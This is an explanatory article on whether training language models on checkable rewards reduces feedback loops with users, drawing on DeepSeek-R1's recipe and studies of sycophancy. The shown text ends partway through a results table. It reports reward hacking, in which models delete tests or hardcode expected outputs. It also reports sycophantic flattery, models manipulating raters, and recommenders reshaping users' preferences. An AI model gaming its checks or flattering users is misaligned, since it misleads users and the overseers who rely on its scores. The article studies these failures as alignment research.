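# Does training on checkable rewards make AI assistants less exposed to feedback loops with their users?

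## How user feedback can form a loop, and what a checkable reward changes

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their behaviour from scores. During training, the model writes many responses, each response gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running a program's tests. A preference reward reflects which outputs people, or a model imitating them, like better. Since late 2024, developers have put far more computing power into training on verifiable rewards. In a user-feedback loop, a model's outputs affect users, the users' reactions shape the next model, and the same users then use that model. Whether training on verifiable rewards makes assistants less exposed to this loop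 is an open question.

Suppose one person asks for 17 × 24, and a program compares the reply with the answer key, 408. Nothing else the model writes can change the key. Another person asks whether to lend her savings to her brother, feels reassured by the reply and presses the thumbs-up. The reply influenced her before she rated it. Her score is the same whether she pressed the button because the advice was sound or because it flattered her, and she gave it long before she could know whether her brother would pay her back. If she returns next month with a stronger preference for reassurance, her next rating will reflect that too.

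### The stages of training

Building an AI assistant starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The resulting model completes text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a string of unrelated web-page fragments. Post-training is the work of turning such a model into an assistant.

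Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example responses, and the model picks up the question-and-answer format by learning to imitate those responses piece by piece.

The next stage is preference training. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, people compared responses to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model on these comparisons to predict human judgements and score new outputs. They then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards responses with high predicted scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the assistant moves away from its starting behaviour, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimising too hard against it exploits its errors. Direct preference optimisation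 (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

According to the RLHF Book, preference training is largely about style. The book gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick practice run and some rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, and no answer key could show which reply is better.

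Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest addition. The model attempts maths problems or programming tasks, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts that pass more likely. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes this as training against an explicit verifier, without the need for human preference labels. Lambert and Timbers (2026) recount in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that the name comes from the paper on Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous two months later.

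The order is less settled than this list suggests. Lambert and Timbers describe several 2026 recipes in which developers train separate specialist models, for instance in maths or code, and then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's outputs. It is hard to tell what fraction of the training in such a recipe relies on preferences.

### What a loop needs

A user-feedback loop requires three things. First, the model's outputs have to affect users' beliefs, their moods, what they expect from an assistant, or whether they keep using the product. Second, the users' reactions have to enter training or influence which model the company releases. Third, the same users have to use the new model, so that the next round of reactions comes from people the old model changed.

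In an A/B test, a developer gives randomly chosen users different versions of a model and compares their reactions. If the developer releases the version users liked better, user approval has shaped the product even if no training step used ratings. In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert counts A/B testing as one of the final training stages.

Breaking one link stops the loop, but the model can still become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users, flatters them or gives way to them even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF may reward a model for winning over its annotators by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This can happen even if the annotators never use the finished product,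 in which case the third link is missing.

With the third link, each round can make the next one worse. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he makes them, the total returns to zero after two exposures and is positive from the third. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why fresh data may not solve the problem. Bob now sincerely wants more conspiracy theories, so a reward model retrained on his current ratings would favour showing them.

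The possible sources of a score differ in how far they permit this.

| Source of the score | Can the model influence the source? | Does the influenced source rate again? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Yes, through the response they are reading | Sometimes, if the same people label later batches; few depend on the model's advice |
| Live users | Yes, over weeks or months of use | Yes, as long as they keep using the product |
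| Model graders (language models that score outputs against written instructions) | Outputs can exploit a grader's biases, but reading them does not change the grader | The same grader scores again, unaltered by what it read |
| Automatic checks | No persuasion is possible; a model can still cheat a badly built check | The same check runs again |

Reward hacking, which means raising the training score in a way the designers did not want, is a real problem with checkable rewards. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, mentions models that delete the tests they are supposed to pass or write the expected outputs straight into the program. The slides also warn that language models used as raters inherit rater biases. In both cases, the score can go up without anyone changing their mind.

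A reward model is harder to place in the table because its place depends on where its data came from. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open post-training recipe with an RLHF stage, reports that an existing public reward model generated all the scores and that the developers collected no new human labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a reward model on the reactions of real users. Their assistant then drew more positive feedback in live A/B tests, but it also found ways to game the signal. Both projects did preference training, but only Meta's ratings came from people who would go on using the assistant.

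### Incentives that stay hidden until something selects for them

A system connected to its users may or may not learn to change them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when this happens, using recommender systems as its main example. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable, whether by narrowing people's interests or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to guess. The paper calls this effect auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change that a learning system causes in the inputs or people it encounters. Some of these shifts are welcome. For example, a collision alarm that works makes collisions rarer, which makes its own predictions wrong.

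Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. The obvious way to hide an incentive for changing users is to make the learner myopic, so that it optimises only the present step. The rewards from changing someone's tastes come later, so they do not count in a myopic learner's score.

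The test of how well this works was a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. After cooperating, the agent gets ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. After defecting, it gets −½ for defecting and −1 for cooperating. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move, but an agent that always defects averages −½ per move, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour in this test, because the agent gives up reward now to change future conditions in its favour. A properly myopic agent should defect, and with a plain learning algorithm the agents almost always did.

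Then the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learned in parallel, and at intervals the program replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still optimised only the current round, and the rewards didn't change. But agents that happened to cooperate tended to be scoring well at selection, so the program copied them. The outer loop thus acted on an incentive to cooperate that the inner learning algorithm had not acted on, and with large populations and frequent selection, cooperation often became the norm.

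Myopia also sometimes failed without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs when given a specially arranged starting point. This happened because the agent's present move was correlated with its previous one, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service and found that selecting among recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner, but also made the audience change faster and its interests drift further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. The simulation had drift built in, so the result is about how much selection adds to it. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%.

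The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that changes one copy moves on before it can benefit, and a competitor benefits instead. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training, with some exceptions in small populations. It did not noticeably slow the drift in the news simulation.

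None of this involved a language model, though the paper notes that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. In a chat product, the nearest counterpart to the outer loop is probably the release decision. A version that leaves its test users a little more dependent, or easier to please, could win an A/B test even though no training step aimed at either effect. The comparison is limited, because a company chooses among a few versions at a time, while the failures in the prisoner's dilemma became common with large populations and short intervals.

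A short horizon also doesn't remove the incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a myopic recommender picks it and one with a longer horizon may not. Flattery in a conversation looks similar, because the user can reward it immediately. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive of this sort.

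### Does the risk shrink or gather?

The optimistic view is that checkable rewards displace human approval in training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2024 (in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog) that RLHF optimises for what looks good to people, as a stand-in for the real goal, and that developers cannot run it for long before the model learns to game the reward model. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes SFT and RLHF as thin stages that use little computation. It says that RLVR can run much longer because its rewards are objective, and that it took over computing power laboratories had meant for pretraining. On this view, an assistant owes most of its recent gains to rewards that don't depend on pleasing anyone, and approval shapes it only briefly. Karpathy goes too far in calling these rewards "non-gameable", as the deleted tests show, and *Reliable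 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also connects verified rewards with reward hacking. That matters less for feedback loops with users than it might seem, because a model that cheats a test has not changed a user.

Pessimists argue that approval still decides persona, tone and much of what counts as helpful, so the risk of feedback loops is greatest there. Karpathy asked in 2024 how anyone would give an objective reward for a summary or a joke. At the end of 2025, RLVR still applied mainly to maths and code, according to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained heavily with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF. His chapter on preference data explains that this data is hard to replace because it is a proxy for wants that nobody can write down as a formula. He also observes in his lecture that labs now engineer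 personality deliberately, and that character training often looks like a tool for retaining users. A commonly cited example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, after tuning on users' thumbs-ups.

This second argument has a gap, because a persona doesn't have to come from users. The same lecture quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on a procedure that uses no human data, in which the model writes queries relevant to a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Live users would be involved again only if the company then tested the resulting personas on them.

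Sycophancy is also an imperfect proxy for the feedback loop. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that preference signals favouring agreement strengthen some forms of sycophancy. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was already present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

People on the two sides are partly answering different questions. One question is whether approval makes up a smaller share of training than it used to. A developer who doubles the amount of RLVR and leaves the preference stage alone has reduced that share, but users' ratings are still used exactly as they were before.

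Exposure is how strongly a user-feedback loop can act on the model, and it can vary independently of share. The *Rufus-Air* recipe includes a full stage of preference training but has almost no exposure, because no user of the finished model rates anything. A company that trained only on checkable rewards but used A/B tests to choose every release would have no preference training and high exposure.

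If approval governs only tone and persona, its effects might stay there, or they might spread into factual answers, code and serious advice. There is some reason to expect them to spread, since all the training stages adjust the same model. *Rufus-Air* reports that other abilities got noticeably worse when its RLHF stage used an unfiltered set of conversation prompts, with coding among the most visible losses. This shows that a preference stage can weaken abilities that a program can check, but it is not evidence that flattery spreads.

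## DeepSeek-R1: checkable rewards first, preferences at the end

DeepSeek-R1's training recipe supports the optimistic view better than any other published recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released the model in January 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a version of the paper that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Simple programs computed the rewards for most of the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, and another language model supplied the preferences.

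### R1-Zero, a model trained without preferences

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward came entirely from two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule checked the model's final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or ran its program against test cases. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

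The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers pass a check worth one point, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 pass, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing more from the check on that question.

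During 10,400 steps of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it how to reason through a problem. The researchers say they didn't use a learned reward model on these tasks because they had seen models exploit such reward models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models is expensive. Lambert's slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* list clean rewards in maths and code as one reason reinforcement learning now works.

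But R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, its output was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, its win rate was 24.7%, against 87.6% for the finished R1. A company that wants people to use its model has a strong reason to add some training on what readers like.

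### The four stages of R1

For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

**Cold start.** The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked solutions. They generated these with R1-Zero and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers acknowledge that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". DeepSeek therefore made a choice that may affect users' trust before it trained R1 on any rewards.

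**Reasoning training.** DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning with the same rules as for R1-Zero, plus a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this extra reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer to read one language at a time. Although the reward serves a human preference, it is calculated with a fixed formula, so readers' later opinions could not change the score.

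**Fine-tuning on selected answers.** The resulting model then answered a large set of reasoning prompts several times each, and the researchers kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, factual questions and translation, partly reused from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier assistant. According to the paper's appendix, they fine-tuned the base model on this collection. If so, the final model learned from the reasoning model by imitating its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, instead describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the reasoning model.

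**Final reinforcement learning.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps and combined three rewards:

total reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward combines accuracy and format scores. The general reward adds a format score to the output of one of two reward models, for helpfulness or safety, depending on the prompt. General prompts and preference rewards appeared only in the last 400 steps, just under a quarter of the stage. General prompts make up a larger share of the paper's data table, which lists about 66,000 of them and 80,000 checkable prompts.

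Although the equation adds all the rewards together, rules score the reasoning prompts and reward models score the general ones. A question about whether to lend savings to a brother would be a general prompt, so no answer key would contribute to the reply's score, however much maths the model had practised.

DeepSeek kept preference training short because of reward hacking. When the researchers used the helpfulness reward model, the reward score rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They warn that more steps with this kind of reward may lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used examples made with human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, makes the related point in Science News' *A look under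 the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that what people like to read is subjective, which makes it an imperfect target for reward-based training.

The order of the stages also had a purpose. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek's own scores show that the stages affected reasoning and general answers differently.

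| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (separate model) | Checkable rewards only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning training | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected answers | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

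On AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two answers was better. Reasoning training raised AIME accuracy by 15 points but had little effect on these judged comparisons. One score rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. The final stage raised them by about 25 and 17 points. Its first 1,300 steps used no preference rewards, so the whole gain can't be attributed to preferences. But the earlier round of checkable rewards had done little for these scores, so the last 400 steps, which added preference rewards, probably account for most of the gain.

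### Whose preferences were they?

DeepSeek-V3 supplied the helpfulness preferences. The researchers gave it a question and two candidate answers and asked which was better. They instructed it to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the candidates, and then consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the verdicts, discarded pairs that were too close, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length. They trained the helpfulness reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

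Some of the helpfulness prompts came from users who had agreed to share their data, but DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answers. The published reward therefore lacks the second link of a user-feedback loop, in which users' reactions enter training or influence a release. If R1 flatters a user and she comes to want more flattery, her new preference does not raise the reward for flattering answers under this recipe.

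A feedback loop with users could still form in two weaker ways. People who use an assistant for months may start asking it different things, and prompts collected later would reflect that, though training would still not reward a model for having caused the change. The company could also use A/B tests to choose which version to release, and this would not appear in the training recipe.

R1's low exposure to its users comes from DeepSeek's choice of judge, not from checkable rewards. DeepSeek could have trained the helpfulness model on thumbs-ups from its own app without changing any other stage. Preference rewards would still have been used in 400 of the 1,700 steps, but R1 would have been exposed to its users. A developer could also make DeepSeek's choice of judge without using RLVR.

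DeepSeek-V3 can reward flattery as a judge even without contact with users. Its own training shaped which answers it favours, and R1 could learn to produce them. The instructions to correct mistakes and favour concise answers should help, though they don't rule out a bias towards agreeable ones. Any resulting sycophancy would be a fixed bias. Some sycophancy might also predate the preference rewards, as in the models that Yang and colleagues studied, because R1's second round of fine-tuning included about 178,000 general examples.

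The choice of judge also makes the benchmark gains harder to interpret. DeepSeek collected its preference pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the 17-point rise on ArenaHard may come from R1 having learned to produce the kind of answer a language model picks when given that prompt. But people also favored R1. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, R1 shared first place soon after its release in a ranking that adjusts for style. These votes came after training, so they had no part in R1's reward.

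### How much can a small preference weight do?

The optimistic argument assumes that giving preferences less weight reduces their influence. Whether it does depends on what else distinguishes the answers and on how freely training can move the model. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a maths question has a known answer, and the model is initially equally likely to give either of two correct replies. One is plain, and the other also praises the user's insight. The check gives both replies 1 point. A preference model scores the flattering reply 0.2 higher, and the total reward is the check's score plus the preference score multiplied by a weight *w*, which the developer sets. Training also includes a KL penalty of strength *b*.

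If training continued until no further improvement was possible, the probability of each reply would be proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / *b*)

The formula has an exponential because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how much each probability has changed. At the optimum, *b* times that logarithm equals the reply's reward plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Solving for the probability gives the formula.

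When we divide one reply's probability by the other's, everything they have in common cancels, including the point for a correct answer. The flattering reply ends up exp(0.2*w* / *b*) times as likely as the plain one.

| Preference weight *w* | KL strength *b* | Exponent | Final probability of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 4 | 98% |

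Cutting the preference weight to a tenth makes a big difference as long as the KL penalty stays the same. If the developer also cuts the penalty to a tenth, perhaps to give the model more room to learn maths, the flattering reply returns to 98%. Making the check worth 10 or 100 points wouldn't change these figures, because both replies pass it.

Now suppose the flattering reply is wrong because it endorses the user's own mistaken answer. It loses the point for correctness but keeps its preference bonus of 0.2, so when *w* is 1, its total reward is 0.8 lower than that of the plain correct reply. With *b* at 0.05, this makes it about nine million times less likely than the plain correct reply. Training would favor the flattering reply only if its weighted bonus exceeded one point. The check therefore strongly suppresses flattery that makes an answer wrong, but it has no effect on flattery that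 accompanies a right answer. Requests for advice have no such check, so the preference reward is the only reward they receive.

R1's KL coefficient was 0.001, much lower than either value in the table. The KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and the researchers replaced that reference with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved between replacements more than how far it moved over the whole run. The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that thousands of steps can take a model far from its starting point, and that updating the reference gives the model room to explore.

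GRPO rescales the rewards first, so 0.001 can't be put straight into the formula. The rescaling can entirely remove the effect of the preference weight. For example, in a group of 16 correct replies, 8 plain and 8 flattering, the flattering replies' rewards might be higher by 0.2 with a weight of 1 and by 0.02 with a weight of 0.1. But the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so in both cases each flattering reply has an advantage of +1 and each plain one −1.

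If just one plain reply in the group fails the check, however, most of the variation in reward comes from that failure. With a preference weight of 0.1, the difference in advantage between a flattering correct reply and a plain correct one falls from 2 to about 0.08. A weak preference therefore has little influence while the model still gets some answers wrong. As the model improves and whole groups pass, it can learn only from the preference. This would apply to any recipe that adds both kinds of reward on the same prompt and rescales them as GRPO does. R1's general prompts had no correctness reward, so the limit of 400 steps probably restrained preferences more than any weighting could have.

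The example assumes that the judge prefers the flattering reply, but a judge instructed to favour concise answers might prefer the plain one. The formula also gives the probability that training would eventually reach. Developers stop well before then, and after 400 steps the probability could be anywhere between the starting 50% and the final value.

The formula also treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on some questions may affect its answers to others. Practice at getting maths right, for example, might make its advice more accurate. DeepSeek's reward hacking result suggests that some spillover does occur, because its helpfulness preferences covered only non-reasoning questions, yet performance fell in competitive programming. The spillover was a loss of ability rather than flattery, as with the coding losses in *Rufus-Air*.

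### What later recipes kept

Developers may have kept training on human feedback since R1 even as their attention moved to RLVR. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, comes close to saying that RLVR has displaced human feedback when he writes that development in 2025 was "essentially dominated by reasoning models using RLVR and GRPO". His list of each year's main focus has RLHF in 2022 and RLVR in 2025, but developers can keep a training stage after they shift their focus to another. Karpathy, in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes RLVR as a "new major stage to add to this mix" of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. He thinks the extra computation came out of pretraining budgets, in which case the amount of preference training need not have changed.

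The published recipes fit Karpathy's description better. Even before R1, DeepSeek used rules to set rewards wherever it could check an answer, and a reward model for work such as creative writing (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). After R1, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that covers more than 20 tasks and includes "preference alignment" for open-ended questions, aimed at helpfulness, engagement and style. When a question has no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data scores the response. Engagement is a worrying target here because a reply can hold someone's attention without doing them any good.

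The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a related model that also handles images. Preference alignment remains one of the two main aims of its general training stage, and it includes factual accuracy as well as helpfulness and suitable style. Responses are scored by rules and by other Qwen models, which compare them with a reference answer. A developer can therefore call a stage preference alignment while basing much of its reward on reference answers.

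Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) divides the work furthest, describing an "all-scenarios" stage in which each kind of task has its own reward service and preference data. For creative writing, reward models compare pairs of responses, and automatic checks test whether the text followed instructions. Empathy and consistency of character guide the data for immersive conversations. In finance, law and medicine, the developers use questions from professional exams to find where the model's answers are unstable, then turn those cases into preference data. The exams provide something closer to an answer key in fields where people seek advice, but they cover only part of an adviser's job because they don't test how the model responds to a worried person who hopes for a particular answer.

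The size of these preference stages is harder to compare with the rest of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the model's total reinforcement learning budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, without separating out preference training, and links longer training to better performance. DeepSeek's cost table for R1 gives a single total of 41,000 GPU-hours and doesn't list the 400 steps separately. These figures support the claim that reinforcement learning has become a major expense. They can't show that developers now do less preference training than before, because a smaller share of a much larger budget could easily be a larger amount.

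Developers still train on preferences, but models now do some of the judging that people used to do. DeepSeek-V3 judged R1's training pairs, and Qwen models scored Qwen3-VL. Other developers use rubrics, which list separate criteria for a good response, and a model checks each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rubrics are only proxies for quality and may become easier to exploit as the model being trained adapts to them.

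Replacing human raters with models probably reduces exposure more than adding maths problems does, provided that the grader isn't trained on users' reactions. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* mentions "user-experience-focused models" that its developers optimise together with detectors for made-up facts. The name could describe models that follow written guidelines or models that learn from what real users do in the product, but only learning from real users would let their changing tastes back into training.

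## Open models measured at each training stage

A published recipe lists a developer's rewards, but researchers need copies of the model from before and after each training stage to find out how each reward changed its behaviour towards users. Few developers release these copies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, lets anyone download its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models as they were after SFT, after preference training with DPO and at the end of training.

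The last stage is RLVR, which trains the model on checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the order for Tülu 3 as SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the newer OLMo 3 follows the same order. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels OLMo 2's final checkpoint as RLVR. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the final model therefore shows how a model changed during RLVR. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, this stage made almost no overall difference to how often the model gave way to users. Earlier stages made larger differences, though not always in the same direction.

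### Claims and objections

Researchers have disagreed about which training stage makes models sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues argued that human preferences were to blame. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In a set of Anthropic's preference data, they also found that whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. But Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A later rerun on OpenAI's base models found little or no such agreement.

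Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these researchers were partly measuring different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Four came from OLMo 2 (base, SFT, DPO and final) and three from Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and final), which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. The other six were the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Three cover general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions, and the fourth is a question set from Sharma and colleagues.

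In the first test, a sentence before the question endorsed one of the options, for example "I think the answer is B." The researchers varied who made the claim (the user, a stranger, a professor, someone who is nearly always wrong) and how forcefully. In the second test, the model answered first, and the user then either questioned the answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") or named another option.

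A simple count of changed answers mixes up how strongly the claim influenced the model and how sure the model was beforehand. To separate them, Yao and colleagues read the probability that the model gave to each option and calculated two quantities:

firmness = log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer), with no suggestion present

push = firmness − the same logarithm with the suggestion present

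The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose one model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 8 to 1 and another by 3 to 1, and a user's claim divides both ratios by 5. The push is log 5, or about 1.6, in both cases. The first model still favours the right answer, by 1.6 to 1, but the second model's ratio drops to 0.6 to 1, so it now favours the wrong one. Only the second model would count as sycophantic, even though the claim influenced both equally.

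Post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. It increased the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy on general knowledge rose by a few points at most. As a result, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models after a claim in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them at least as much. This firmness also makes them less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

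*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 56 open models. On the same questions, instruction-tuned models gave in to pressure 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a stronger initial preference for the truth. After adjusting for the wider spread of the tuned models' scores, the researchers found no reliable change in sensitivity to pressure. The benefit also depended on size. Tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

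### What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources in much the same way as the models trained from them. For instance, a professor's claim usually had more effect than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons in each of five lineages on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more effect in both the base and released models.

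Some of this deference is hardly social. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. A language model is more likely to output a letter it has just read, and post-training builds on that tendency.

The results were different when the user objected to an answer. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did at every level of firmness. OLMo 2's base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. On the fifth of general-knowledge questions where they were least firm, the released models gave up more than half of their correct answers. On the fifth where they were firmest, they gave up between 6% and 52%, although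 the objection included no reason or alternative answer.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61–100%. The SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 all gave up every one of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would give up weakly held answers more readily than firm ones. Qwen2.5's released model came closer to that pattern. It gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and it kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did.

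Gupta and colleagues attribute more of the problem to post-training. They tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong labels and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as the instruction-tuned model. Qwen2.5 was the exception, with about 5,600 switches before tuning and 3,700 after.

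According to Yao and colleagues, the two sets of results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers, which can miss influence already present in a base model. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because in Yao and colleagues' own single-prompt test, base models changed their answers more often than post-trained models, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. The choice of cues may explain part of the difference, since six of the seven cues have no close counterpart among Yao and colleagues' suggestions.

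### From the preference stage to the final model

The clearest figures on RLVR come from Blank and colleagues. They chose 1,000 general-knowledge questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly at first, then had a simulated user object to the answers. Eleven of the objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately.", named no alternative. Six others named a specific wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model changed to a wrong one.

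| Model | User's objection | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | No alternative | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
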